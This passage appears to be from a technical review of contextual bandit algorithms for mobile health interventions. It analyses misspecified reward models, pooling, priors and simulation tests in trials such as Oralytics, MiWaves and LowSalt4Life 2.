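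estimated average = m(S)·α₀ + π × f(S)·α₁ + (A − π) × f(S)·β

The first two terms approximate the square bracket in the derivation, and β holds the weights of the treatment effect. If the first two terms predict the bracket correctly (65 seconds in this example), both kinds of session yield an estimate of exactly 10. If they predict it badly, the estimates are noisier but still correct on average, apart from the influence of the prior. The linear candidates in the 2022 Oralytics guidelines have the same form, so they have 10 weights: four for the baseline, three for the term with π and three for the treatment effect.

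Liao and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated versions of the 37 participants in the first HeartSteps study, and it beat standard Thompson sampling for 29 of them. This is weak evidence for centring, because the algorithm also accounted for the delayed effects of messages. The simulated baseline reward was also linear in the same features the algorithm used, so centring had little to correct beyond any patterns over time left in the recorded errors.

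### What the algorithm learns when the effect model is wrong too

If no choice of β makes f(S)·β equal to T(S), the centred regression settles on the weights that minimise

average of π(1 − π) × (T(S) − f(S)·β)²

The algorithm eventually learns the best available fit to the true effect, with some decisions weighted more than others. A decision made with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one made with probability 0.9 or 0.1 has a weight of 0.09. The algorithm sets these probabilities, so what it learns depends partly on its own choices.

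Suppose a message adds 20 seconds in the first half of a trial and nothing in the second, but the algorithm assumes the effect is constant.

| Sending probability, first half | Sending probability, second half | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 14.7 s |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 s |

The people and their responses are the same in all three rows. If a message had to add 10 seconds to be worth sending, the algorithm would keep sending in the second row and stop in the third.

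If the model fits the effect as a constant, the estimate is always a weighted average of the real effects, so it can't be negative when every real effect is positive. If the model fits a line instead, the estimate can still be negative in some states. Liao and colleagues warn that without centring, the estimates may not converge to any useful approximation.

The dependence on past choices can also keep an algorithm on a bad policy. Suppose a message adds 20, 5 and 20 seconds of brushing after a poor, average and good week respectively, and the three kinds of week are equally common. The algorithm knows the baseline exactly and fits a straight line to the gains from the messages it has sent. If by chance it starts out sending almost always after poor and average weeks and hardly ever after good ones, the line runs through 20 and 5 and predicts −10 seconds after a good week. The algorithm then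 goes on withholding messages that would have added 20 seconds. If it instead starts out sending almost always after average and good weeks and hardly ever after poor ones, it goes on withholding them after poor weeks. If it starts out sending equally often in all three situations, the line is flat at 15 seconds and the algorithm sends everywhere, which is correct. Each policy produces data that lead the algorithm to keep following it, so the policy a given trial ends up with depends on chance early in the trial.

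Tighter limits on the sending probability can let the algorithm escape the trap. If it sends with probability 0.95 where it favours sending and 0.05 where it does not, the line predicts −3.8 seconds after a good week, and the algorithm continues not to favour sending there. With limits of 0.9 and 0.1, it sends enough messages after good weeks to raise the prediction to 0.7 seconds, so it starts to favour sending there. Action centring would also avoid this particular trap, because π(1 − π) is the same at 0.05 as at 0.95.

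### Policies that never settle

This kind of instability can affect widely used algorithms such as LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that always takes the action with the highest plausible reward, meaning its estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that with a wrong reward model, LinUCB's choices in a given state may keep oscillating, or settle differently in different runs, even with unlimited data. This can happen when the population never changes, with every state and its possible outcomes drawn from one fixed distribution, independently of what came before. The result is theoretical and does not establish how often this happens.

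Guo and Xu also prove that estimates made after the experiment with *inverse probability weighting* converge to the best fit for the whole population, even if the reward model is wrong. This method divides each observation by the probability of the action taken. If the algorithm sent messages only 5 per cent of the time after good weeks, each of those messages counts 20 times. In the example of the three situations, this gives every situation its true share and recovers the flat line, whatever the algorithm chose to do. The estimates have approximately normal errors, so ordinary confidence intervals work.

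The main conditions are:

- The fixed distribution described above generates the states and outcomes.
- The choice of action depends only on the recorded history and current state, apart from deliberate randomisation.
- Every action keeps some minimum probability, which may shrink over time if it does so slowly enough.
- In each state, the inverse of each action's probability settles down, after rescaling if the probability is shrinking.

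(There are also technical conditions on the smoothness and variance of the quantities in the estimate.)

The first condition excludes people who tire of messages or whose habits drift, so the theorem does not cover Oralytics participants or most of their simulated counterparts. The last condition excludes algorithms that behave like LinUCB in the bad cases. In the 2025 version of *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu give a simple principle for meeting this condition. A policy settles if the summary statistics it depends on settle at a point where a small change in them changes the policy only slightly. Rules that switch abruptly between actions do not satisfy this principle when the estimated effect settles at the switching point.

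### Other protections and their costs

Limits on the sending probability ensure that the algorithm keeps collecting data on both sending and not sending. For a given number of decisions, the variance of an estimated effect is proportional to 1/(π(1 − π)), where π is the probability of sending. For the same precision, an algorithm that sends with probability 0.9 needs about 2.8 times as much data as one that sends with probability 0.5, and one that sends with probability 0.99 needs about 25 times as much. The second HeartSteps study kept the probability between 0.1 and 0.8. Over its 450 decision times, a person who was always available for suggestions but never benefited from them would still receive at least 45 on average.

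In practice that person would get more, because Thompson sampling keeps experimenting while the estimate of the effect is uncertain. For one HeartSteps pilot participant, the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the sending probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high.

**Informative priors** help the algorithm behave sensibly before it has much data. The HeartSteps team based its priors on the first study. For features with a statistically significant influence, it used the estimated weight as the prior mean. For the others, it used a mean of zero and half the usual standard deviation, so that they would affect decisions only if the new data gave strong evidence for them.

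A wrong prior takes a long time to correct. One person's data from a whole Oralytics trial would give an estimated effect with a standard error of about 10 seconds. If the prior has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, those data get only a fifth of the weight. A prior that is 10 seconds too high would then leave the estimate about 8 seconds too high at the end of the trial.

Besides introducing the bias described earlier, pooling makes participants statistically dependent on one another, because one person's response on Monday may change what everybody else receives the following week. Gazi and colleagues point out that this generally invalidates the usual methods of analysis, which assume independent participants.

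**Data-adaptive model selection** lets the reward model grow as data come in. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe its use in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The app may send a notification when someone arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, and the reward is whether they open the app within 30 minutes. With five yes-or-no context variables, a model without interactions has 6 weights besides the constant. A model with all the interactions between pairs of variables, and between those pairs and the notification, has 31. (The paper gives a total of 50, apparently because it counts each pair twice.)

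The LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm includes an interaction only if the data contain enough observations of the relevant combinations, and it caps the number of interactions. It also combines pooled and individual weights and uses priors that shrink complicated interactions more strongly than simple terms.

The team compared the adaptive algorithm with a simple one and a complicated one in two simulated settings. In the first, notifications worked equally well in every context, but the baseline contained interactions that the simple model lacked. The simple algorithm still had the lowest regret, followed by the adaptive one and then the complicated one. In the second setting, the effect of a notification depended heavily on context. The adaptive and complicated algorithms did about equally well, and the simple one did much worse.

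As the theory would suggest, a wrong baseline did little harm, while a wrong treatment effect did a lot. The adaptive algorithm's small disadvantage in the first setting was also much smaller than its large advantage in the second. However, the complicated algorithm ran on only five simulated data sets per setting because each simulation took over 14 days.

Model selection can choose only among features the app records. The second setting used exactly the terms in the complicated model, so it didn't test what happens when an influential feature is missing altogether. Withholding such a feature, as the Oralytics team did, would have been a harder test for the adaptive algorithm.

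### Trials that disagree however many people take part

A wrong reward model can also undermine what researchers learn from a trial. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* examines this problem for algorithms that pool data across users. Its simplest example, described earlier, has two decision times. A message has no effect at the first and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, but the algorithm assumes a constant effect.

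Thompson sampling also fails here, even though it has no sharp switching point. Its sending probability depends on the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty in that estimate. After the first decision, the estimate is pure noise, and as more people join, the noise and the uncertainty shrink at the same rate. Their ratio is therefore as random with a million participants as with a thousand. In a large trial, the sending probability at the second decision is about equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average reward per decision can be anywhere from −0.125 to 0. The average over many repetitions of the trial would be −0.0625, but a research team sees the result of only one.

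*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* calls an algorithm *replicable* if two independent repetitions of a trial produce nearly the same policy, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of participants grows. This must hold at every decision time and over the whole range of environments considered. If the algorithm is replicable and keeps experimenting enough, standard least-squares estimates converge to a single value even when both the algorithm's model and the analysts' model are wrong. Unlike Guo and Xu's theorem, the proof allows people to change over time and to respond to earlier messages. The proof requires many participants instead of many decisions per person, and it assumes that everyone joins at once, whereas Oralytics enrolled people gradually.

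One replicable method is *Boltzmann sampling*, which uses a smooth curve to turn the estimated effect into a probability:

probability of sending = p + (1 − 2p) / (1 + exp(−s × estimated effect))

Here p is the minimum probability and s sets the steepness of the curve. The rule does not divide by the uncertainty. In the example with two decision times, the estimate approaches zero as more people join, so the sending probability approaches 0.5 in every repetition. The deployed Oralytics algorithm is replicable for a similar reason. Its modified Thompson sampling also uses a smooth rule.

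Smoothness reduces reward somewhat. If p is 0.1 and s is 0.1 per second, an effect of 20 seconds gives a sending probability of 80 per cent, but an effect of 3 seconds gives only 56 per cent, even when the algorithm is certain the effect is real.

The paper's synthetic simulation shows how large this loss can be. Each simulated person has 50 decision times, and their outcome depends on the current message and on how many messages they have received recently. The algorithm is given only the previous outcome, so its reward model is wrong. The simulation compares Boltzmann sampling with *ε-greedy*, which has a fixed high probability of taking the action it estimates to be best and otherwise takes the other action. Each result comes from 1,000 simulated trials.

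| | Boltzmann sampling | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome, 1,000 people | 0.213 | 0.46 |
| Standard 95% intervals containing the true value, 100 people | 95.0% | 61.1% |
| Standard 95% intervals containing the true value, 1,000 people | 93.8% | 23.1% |

Sending at random half the time would give an average outcome of about 0.05. The ε-greedy algorithm gave the simulated participants much better outcomes than Boltzmann sampling did, but a confidence interval calculated from one of its trials would usually have missed the true value. Recruiting more people made this worse. With 1,000 people, the variance between trials was about 16 times what the standard formula implied, so the intervals were far too narrow. For Boltzmann sampling, a corrected formula that allows for the dependence between participants raised the coverage with 1,000 people to 95.5 per cent.

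The problem did not appear in the paper's Oralytics simulation, where the confidence intervals were accurate. With 100 people and 140 decision times each, average brushing quality was also nearly the same under both algorithms, at 94.0 seconds for Boltzmann sampling and 94.1 for ε-greedy.

The sign constraint may be part of the reason, because with it every repetition of the trial should learn that sending is better for a user who has not had too many messages. Replicability is hardest to achieve when the two actions are almost equally good. With only 100 people, ordinary variation between participants could also hide differences between the learned policies. A harder test would use simulated users for whom messages help in some states, do harm in others and have no effect on average. It would also increase the number of users to see whether the results of repeated trials converge.

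## Running the test and reading the results

Trella and colleagues ran their candidate algorithms on the simulated users and compared the outcomes, because theorems about very long runs or very large trials do not show which algorithm will learn best from 72 people with 140 decisions each.

### The procedure

For one candidate in one environment variant, the 2022 test works like this:

1. Draw 72 simulated users at random, with replacement, from the 32 fitted to ROBAS 2.
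2. Admit four of them each week.
3. At each decision time, work out each active user's state from their simulated history, and give the algorithm only the features in its reward model.
4. Compute the probability that a message would help under the algorithm's current beliefs. Raise it to 0.35 or lower it to 0.75 if it falls outside that range, and send a message with the resulting probability.
5. Generate the seconds brushed from the user's formula, which includes the withheld features, and cap the result at 180.
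6. After every 14 decision times, update the algorithm's beliefs with the data so far.
7. Once every user has completed 140 decision times, record each user's average outcome.
8. Repeat steps 1 to 7 until there are 100 simulated trials.

With six candidates and four variants, this comes to 2,400 simulated trials and about 24 million decisions.

The linear candidates start with a prior centred on zero, so they send messages half the time until the first update. An algorithm that learns from each user separately repeats this stage for every user, while a pooled one goes through it once. When the last four users join in week 18, the pooled algorithm already has data from 7,000 decisions about other people.

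Some candidates pool users in groups of four, by entry date in the main text and at random in the appendix. The difference doesn't matter here because users enter in random order, so those who join together are no more alike than any others.

### Two scores

The main score is the average outcome over all users and decision times. The other is the 25th percentile of users' individual averages, the value that a quarter of users fall below. The researchers calculate it for each trial and average it over the 100 trials. They include it because a good overall average could hide poor results for some users.

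However, the 25th percentile depends heavily on how people brush without messages. Someone who skips most sessions will be in the bottom quarter even if the algorithm always makes the right choice. If messages reduce another user's brushing from 150 seconds to 130, that user still stays well above the bottom quarter. In a simulation, researchers could also compute each user's gain over receiving no messages and report the 25th percentile of those gains. This would identify the people the algorithm serves badly, whatever their starting point.

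### Six candidates in four variants

Each candidate pairs one of two reward models, linear or zero-inflated Poisson, with one of three levels of pooling. The table gives each candidate's main score in seconds, with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.6.

| Reward model and pooling | No drift, individual effects | Drift, individual effects | No drift, shared effects | Drift, shared effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
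| Zero-inflated, each user separately | 100.0 | 102.6 | 107.2 | 109.4 |
| Zero-inflated, groups of four | 100.5 | 103.0 | 108.2 | 110.2 |
| Zero-inflated, all users | 100.8 | 103.4 | 108.4 | 110.5 |
| Linear, each user separately | 97.2 | 99.7 | 103.7 | 105.6 |
| Linear, groups of four | 99.8 | 102.3 | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| Linear, all users | 101.3 | 104.0 | 109.0 | 111.2 |

The linear model pooled over all users ranked first in every variant. It also had the highest 25th percentile, with 69.8 seconds in the first variant and 81.7 in the last, compared with 69.4 and 80.4 for the pooled zero-inflated model.

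The lead over the pooled zero-inflated model is only 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on the main score, or about one standard error of a single score. If the two candidates were tested on independently drawn users, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.8 seconds. Even averaged over the four variants, the lead would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

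The lead is suspiciously steady for independent draws, though. Four differences that each had a standard error of 0.8 seconds would very rarely fall within 0.2 seconds of one another. The most likely explanation is that the team reused the same random draws for every candidate, so most of the luck in who enters a trial cancels out when they are compared. The lead would then be more reliable than the published standard errors suggest. But the differences would also be steady if each candidate had its own draws and kept them in all four variants, because the same luck would repeat four times. Standard errors for the differences themselves would have removed the doubt.

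The benefit of pooling is much clearer for the linear model, which gains 4.1 to 5.6 seconds by learning from all users together instead of from each user separately. That gain is at least five standard errors, even with independent draws. The zero-inflated model gains only about 1 second.

The comparison does not include a policy that learns nothing. In the version without drift, the simulated users would average roughly 78 seconds without messages, and the winner scored 101. If the winner sent messages about 75 per cent of the time, each message added about 30 seconds, and deciding by coin toss at every decision time would have scored about 94. A fixed policy of sending at the maximum permitted rate might have scored about as well as the winner. Without such a benchmark, nobody can tell how much of the winner's score came from matching messages to people and situations.

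### Did the simpler model win because it was simpler?

Trella and colleagues expected the zero-inflated model to perform best because it is better suited to an outcome that is often zero. They think it did worse than the linear model because it has more weights to estimate and so needs more data, while the linear model better balances bias and variance.

The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Suppose a simple model's estimate of a treatment effect has a bias of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 4 seconds, while a richer model's estimate is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 7. The simple model has the lower error, at 9 + 16 = 25 against 49. With four times as much data, both standard deviations halve, and the errors fall to 13 for the simple model and about 12 for the richer one. The simple model's advantage therefore disappears as data accumulate.

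The results show the opposite. When each algorithm learns from one user, and data are scarcest, the zero-inflated model does better than the linear model by 2.8 to 3.8 seconds. The difference shrinks to 0.6 to 0.8 seconds in groups of four, and the linear model does better only when the algorithms pool all the data. So the number of weights can't be the main reason for this pattern.

The prior is a likely contributor. Trella and colleagues give every weight in both models a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and call these priors uninformative. This is fair for the zero-inflated model, whose weights are on logarithmic scales. But unless the code rescales the outcome, the linear model's weights are in seconds, so under its prior, an effect of 30 seconds is almost impossible. In a simplified calculation with one constant effect of 30 seconds, an algorithm learning from one user would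 typically need about 64 decision times, or more than four weeks, before it sent at the maximum rate. With a flat prior, it would do so after the first weekly update. Pooled data outweigh the prior within weeks, so the prior mainly slows the linear candidates that learn from few users. The table therefore probably overstates the value of pooling for a linear model.

The text defines the sending probability as the chance that sending is the better action, but the formula printed for the zero-inflated candidates gives the chance that brushing time is above zero. If the program followed the formula, these candidates would have sent most often to people who were likely to brush anyway. They would also have had little to gain from pooling, which matches the table. The formula may only be a misprint, and the released code should show whether it is.

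The pooled zero-inflated model may also fall slightly behind because the algorithm approximates its posterior with a random search called Metropolis–Hastings. With thousands of observations, errors in this approximation could matter more than the 14 weights. Even if the two models' scores are tied, the linear one has the advantages of an exact update and action centring.

### The missing control

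Because all six candidates lacked the same features, their scores do not show by how many seconds the misspecified reward model reduced brushing. The reduction for the winner could be close to zero, or it could be several seconds that a better choice of features would have recovered.

To measure the loss, the team would restore the withheld features and rerun each candidate on the same simulated users with the same random draws. In the variants without drift, this means adding the share of recent sessions with brushing to the baseline and the weekend indicator to the treatment effect, which would increase the number of weights in the linear model from 10 to 13. In the variants with drift, also adding the day of the study would bring the total to 16.

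The difference in scores would combine two effects, because the restored features give the larger model better information but also more weights to estimate. With little data, adding these features could even lower the score. Repeating both runs with many more decisions per user would show how much of the difference remains once the weights are well estimated. A further run, in which the algorithm knows the true treatment effects, would give the highest score any learner could reach.

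Neither the 2022 comparison nor the 2024 one includes these runs. The closest equivalent is in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, which trains algorithms on a simulated walking app. Two psychological variables, habituation and the risk that the user abandons the app, are either visible to the algorithm or hidden from it. A message tailored to the wrong context raises the abandonment risk by 0.4, and the user leaves when it reaches 1, so three such mistakes in a row make the user leave.

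Hiding both variables drastically worsened the policies from *value-function* methods, which learn how much future reward each action leads to, but affected those from *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly, much less. The value-function method in this experiment estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state. If two users look identical but one is about to quit, the method gives both the same estimate, and the error feeds into its other estimates. The policy-gradient method uses the total reward that actually followed, so its learning rule remains valid when part of the state is hidden.

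The Oralytics algorithm also learns from observed outcomes and never from its own estimates of future value, so it avoids that chain of errors. But the experiment doesn't show how much a hidden feature would hurt its performance, because the walking simulator differs in two ways. It places no limit on training, and its hidden variables respond to the algorithm's messages, whereas messages can't change whether it is a weekend.

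Two studies of bandits include part of the control. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) compares correctly specified and misspecified models of a treatment's efficacy and safety over 1,000 simulated trials. The misspecified models had higher regret but similar bias in the estimated treatment effects. This supports the expectation that a wrong model increases regret, but the size of the increase in a drug trial does not apply to toothbrushing prompts.

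*Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) tests algorithms with either the true baseline model or a constant in its place, including in a mobile health simulator. For these runs, it reports statistical power, the probability that a later analysis detects a real effect. Power mostly stayed close to 0.8 with the wrong baseline. When the treatment-effect model was wrong, LinUCB was the least robust, with power falling to just above 0.4 in the worst case. These results matter to researchers planning an analysis, but participants could still lose a good deal of reward while power stays high.

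Gonzalez and colleagues measure regret when they compare simple and complicated models for the salt-reduction app, but their simple model lacks interactions between recorded features rather than a feature itself. The matched runs would still be needed to estimate directly how much worse a pooled bandit performs without the withheld features in a trial the size of Oralytics.

### Information that leaked into the algorithm

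A fair test gives the algorithm only what it could know before a real trial. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that the 2022 linear candidates had extra information, because their noise variance (the amount of random variation around the predicted outcome) was set from ROBAS 2, the data used to build the simulated users.

The assumed noise variance determines how quickly the algorithm acts on its estimates. Suppose it estimates that a message adds 5 seconds, with a true standard error of 10. With a flat prior, it should send with probability 0.69. If it assumed half the true noise standard deviation, it would compute a standard error of 5 and a probability of 0.84, which the limit would reduce to 0.75. If it assumed twice the true value, the probability would be 0.60. In a real trial, the designers would have to guess or learn the noise variance and could make either mistake. The zero-inflated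 model has no such setting, so knowing the true variance helped only the linear candidates. Trella and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason that the linear candidates kept up.

More information can leak through the prior. The team's early tests with priors built from ROBAS 2 could not distinguish a fast learner from a slow one, because both started with nearly the right answer. The published comparison avoids this by centring every prior on zero.

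For the 2024 tests, Trella and colleagues used separate data for the algorithm and the simulated users. They took both the prior and the noise variance (3,878) from the nine pilot participants, and built the simulated users from ROBAS 3. The new prior may even have put the algorithm at a disadvantage. Under that prior, messages help only people who opened the app the day before, whereas the simulated users' response to messages doesn't depend on opening the app. The algorithm therefore had to correct a false assumption, as it might have to in a real trial.

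### What the 2024 tests settled

By 2024 the team had chosen the linear model with action centring. The new tests compared eight versions of it, combining separate or pooled learning, daily or weekly updates, and two slopes for the curve that converts the algorithm's estimates into sending probabilities. The team ran each version 100 times in each of twelve environment variants, with 70 users per trial and five joining every two weeks. The team then fixed those three choices, tuned the cost weights, and compared two dates for starting to use what the algorithm had learned.

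The simulation also included a practical problem with the app, which receives new decisions only when the user opens it. Each time, it downloads a schedule for the next 70 days. The first day uses current data, and the rest of the first two weeks uses partly outdated data. After that, the schedule decides at random whether to send each message, with a 50% chance. A user who stops opening the app still gets messages, but the algorithm can no longer adapt them.

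The table shows how each choice changed the main score. Any averages are over the twelve variants. The first three rows use cost weights of 100 for both costs, while the remaining rows use the team's final values for every setting except the one being tested.

| Decision | Options | Difference in score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | each user separately, or everyone | pooling better by 0.25 to 1.26 s | everyone |
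| Updates | daily or weekly | daily better by 0.04 s on average | weekly |
| Slope | 0.515 or 5.15 | steeper better by 0.12 s on average | 0.515 |
| Cost weights | 100 and 100, or 80 and 40 | lower weights better by about 0.25 s on average | 80 and 40 |
| Start of learned decisions | after the 5th or the 15th participant joins | later start better by 0.02 s on average | 15th |

Pooling was the only choice with a clear advantage in the scores. It did better on the main score in all 48 comparisons, across twelve variants and four combinations of the other settings. Trella and colleagues report that it also did better on the 25th percentile in every variant, but their figures show three exceptions in 48, each smaller than the standard error of a single score. Pooling's advantage is far smaller than the 4 to 6 seconds reported in 2022, as expected given the weaker simulated effects and less restrictive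 prior.

These results also support the suspicion that candidates share their random draws. At the chosen slope, switching between daily and weekly updates changed the pooled algorithm's score by at most about 0.2 seconds in every variant. With independent draws, chance alone would typically have produced differences of about 0.7 seconds.

The tests showed that the team could choose the update frequency and slope based on other priorities with little loss in performance. Weekly updates make standard errors easier to calculate after the trial. They probably perform almost as well as daily updates in simulation because many users do not open the app every day, so a daily update would often fail to reach them.

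The slope belongs to the smooth rule that replaced ordinary Thompson sampling:

probability of sending = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5 × exp(−b × treatment effect))

Here b is the slope, and the effect is in seconds of surrogate reward. The algorithm averages this probability over its current beliefs about the effect. If it were certain that a message had no effect, it would send the message with probability 0.3. With a slope of 0.515, that probability would rise to 0.49 if it were certain of a 3-second effect, and to 0.78 for a 10-second effect. With a slope of 5.15, a 1-second effect would be enough to reach 0.78. The team chose the slope of 0.515 because it keeps decisions more random, which gives later analyses more statistical power.

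The team calculated 0.515 by dividing 20 by 38.83, the residual standard deviation in ROBAS 3, so the algorithm still received a little information from the simulator's data. A slope ten times as steep changed the average score by only 0.12 seconds, so this information can hardly have affected the results.

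## Simulators for cannabis use, physical activity and drinking

A toothbrush sensor measures the Oralytics outcome twice a day, within hours of each message. Other health apps depend on outcomes that people report themselves or that change over weeks. Researchers have therefore built different kinds of simulated users for these apps, and the algorithm's model is wrong in different ways.

### Cannabis use: MiWaves

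MiWaves is an app that sends messages to cannabis users aged 18 to 25. Its trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, who each took part for 30 days with two decisions a day. The algorithm, reBandit, does not try to reduce cannabis use directly. Its reward is a score for engagement with the app:

- 0 for ignoring the app
- 1 for browsing it without completing the check-in
- 2 for completing the check-in
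- 3 for completing it and reporting having thought about or used an idea from the messages

The team assumes that people who engage more will use less cannabis.

reBandit is a compromise between pooling and learning from each user separately. Each user's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal deviation. The algorithm estimates from the data how large these deviations tend to be, and relies less on other people's data when they are large.

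The simulated users come from SARA, an earlier study of an app that collected data on substance use. SARA had 70 participants, and the team kept the 42 with enough data on cannabis use. For each of them it fitted a *multinomial logistic regression*, which gives every possible score a probability:

P(score = c) = exp(x·w_c) / [exp(x·w_0) + exp(x·w_1) + exp(x·w_2) + exp(x·w_3)]

Here w_c is the list of weights for score c, and x is a list of twelve features. Six describe the situation: a constant, survey completion, time in the app, amount of cannabis used, weekend and day of the study. The other six are the same features multiplied by the action. Only differences between the scores' weights matter, so each person's model has 36 free weights, estimated from at most 29 evenings. According to *reBandit*, the team overfitted these models on purpose to capture the noise in people's behaviour as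 well as their habits.

The team also had to invent some of the data. SARA recorded nothing equivalent to a score of 3, so the team randomly changed about half of the completed surveys to 3s. SARA also had only one decision a day, so the team split each day's cannabis use between morning and evening. It then multiplied the amounts by 1.5 because it expected heavier users in MiWaves.

reBandit knows only three yes-or-no facts about a user: whether recent engagement was high, whether it is evening, and whether the last check-in reported cannabis use. It doesn't know the amount of cannabis, the time spent in the app, the day of the study or whether it is a weekend. Its model has a separate value for each of the eight combinations of the three facts, so it can represent any pattern in them. Its errors in the average reward come from the information it lacks.

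The simulator takes each person's cannabis use from the SARA records, filling in missing values, regardless of which messages the algorithm sends. A simulated message can raise engagement but can't change cannabis use, so the simulations can't test the assumption that links engagement to cannabis use.

### A limit on the effect of a message

Messages in SARA had little effect, about 0.12 standard deviations of the score in the fitted models. The team wanted two stronger settings, with effects of about 0.15 and 0.3, and changed only the constant part of each user's response. It gave the score of 0 the smallest weight, so that a message would make a zero less likely, and gave the scores of 2 and 3 equal weights. It then tried several multipliers, simulating the 42 users 500 times for each. A multiplier of 1 gave an effect of 0.18, and the team chose 0.7 for the weaker setting and 2.5 for the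 stronger one.

Larger multipliers hardly increased the effect, which levelled off at 0.35 to 0.4. *reBandit* attributes this ceiling to the form of the model, in which the probabilities must add up to 1. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. A message boosts scores of 2 and 3 equally, so even an extremely strong one can raise the average only to about 2.5. Simulated users already average about 2.1 when the app sends messages at random. The largest possible gain is therefore about 0.4 points, which is an effect of about 0.4 because the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.

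Testing much stronger effects would require a different model. The ceiling on effect size is probably harmless for phone notifications, and it prevents implausibly large responses like those in the first Oralytics simulators.

### What the cannabis simulations found

The main test used 500 simulated trials of 120 users in each of 15 environment variants, which combined three effect strengths with five levels of habituation. In the habituation variants, recent messages lower engagement itself, whereas the Oralytics rule reduces only the response to later messages.

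reBandit has no feature for the number of recent messages. It learns from a reward that deducts the same charge for every message to a given user, however many that user has just received. This makes the test fairer than the Oralytics one, where the penalty and the simulated users shared the same thresholds.

The table gives the average total score per user, out of a possible 180. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 0.2 points either way.

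| Message effect | Habituation | reBandit | Pooled algorithm | Sending at random half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted to SARA | none | 128.54 | 127.78 | 127.83 |
| Multiplier 0.7 | none | 129.44 | 129.10 | 128.97 |
| Multiplier 2.5 | none | 132.25 | 132.21 | 131.05 |
| As fitted to SARA | strong, all users | 119.55 | 119.60 | 110.29 |
| Multiplier 2.5 | strong, all users | 121.19 | 121.22 | 115.39 |

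reBandit never did noticeably worse than the pooled algorithm, and its largest lead was 0.76 points. That lead came in the first row, where the team had not forced messages to help everyone. As *reBandit* acknowledges, the imposed effects make users more alike, which removes the differences that reBandit is designed to exploit. But the fitted effects may exaggerate those differences. With so few evenings per person, much of the fitted response is noise, and in a simulated user that noise becomes a permanent trait that an algorithm can learn.

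Both learning algorithms beat random sending by about 9 points when users tired quickly and messages had little effect. Much of this gain may come from sending fewer messages. A comparison with a fixed policy of sending at the minimum permitted probability, 0.2, would have shown how much.

For the final design, the team compared 24 versions of the algorithm in nine simulator variants without habituation. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that the version with a single constant treatment effect consistently scored best. The team had expected this, because it had built the simulated effects almost entirely from a constant. It still chose the version with all eight combinations, because the extra complexity did little harm in the simulations and might matter for real people. That choice was sensible, since the ranking mostly reflected the simulator's design.

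The algorithm's prior and its initial noise variance also came from SARA, so it started with information about the people it was tested on. The prior for the treatment effect had a mean of zero, which limits this advantage.

### Physical activity: rules in place of fitted users

*StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) simulates people who receive messages encouraging them to walk. Karine and Marlin wrote rules for how people respond and added random variation, instead of fitting a model to data. Their simulator extends the walking simulator from *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*.

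At each step the user is in one of two contexts, such as stressed or not stressed, with equal probability. The algorithm can stay silent, send a general message, or send a message tailored to either context. With the default settings, before the random variation, the rules are:

- **Habituation** rises by 0.05 with every message, up to a maximum of 1, and falls by 10 per cent at every silent step.
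- **Disengagement risk** rises by 0.4 after a message tailored to the wrong context and falls by 10 per cent after any other message. The user leaves when it passes a threshold.
- **Step count** is a base level plus (1 − habituation) × a bonus. General messages and correctly tailored ones have different bonuses, and wrongly tailored ones have none.

A new user who receives a message at every step stops responding after 20 messages, then needs seven steps without one to recover half of the response. These rules keep effects plausible by design, since habituation can reduce the benefit of a message to zero but cannot make it negative, and harm comes only through disengagement.

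The algorithm may have to infer the context from a noisy signal that averages 0 in one context and 1 in the other. At the default noise standard deviation of 0.4, choosing the more likely context gives the wrong answer about 11 per cent of the time. At a standard deviation of 2, it does so about 40 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing.

Suppose an algorithm always tailors its messages to the more likely context. At an error rate of 40 per cent, the expected change in disengagement risk per message is

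0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 × current risk

This is positive at every level of risk up to 1, so on average the user moves closer to leaving. At an error rate of 11 per cent, the upward and downward changes balance at a risk of about 0.47, and two errors in quick succession could still make the user leave. An algorithm given the probability of each context, and not just which is more likely, can send a general message when the context is uncertain.

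In the main reported experiment, however, Karine and Marlin gave the algorithms the true context, habituation level and disengagement risk. Methods that plan ahead reached an average total of about 3,000 steps, compared with about 1,500 for Thompson sampling. The context signal was very noisy, but the algorithms didn't rely on it, so Thompson sampling did worse because it ignores delayed effects, not because it misread the context. The algorithms also trained on 1,500 simulated episodes, far more than the number of participants in any of the trials described here.

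Researchers can replace the true context with the inferred one, or hide it, without changing the simulated user, so the simulator is well suited to the matched runs that the Oralytics tests lacked. However, nobody has estimated its rules from data, so the size of any loss depends on numbers the designers chose.

### Long-term activity: ADAPT

The ADAPT simulator combines fitted users with a hidden psychological state. Its designers scheduled the trial to begin in fall 2026, with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks each. For about half of them, an algorithm will decide twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to suggest some activity. The outcome is a weekly survey score, from 1 to 7, for how patients feel about being active. Twelve decisions therefore share one outcome, and each patient provides only about 36 outcomes.

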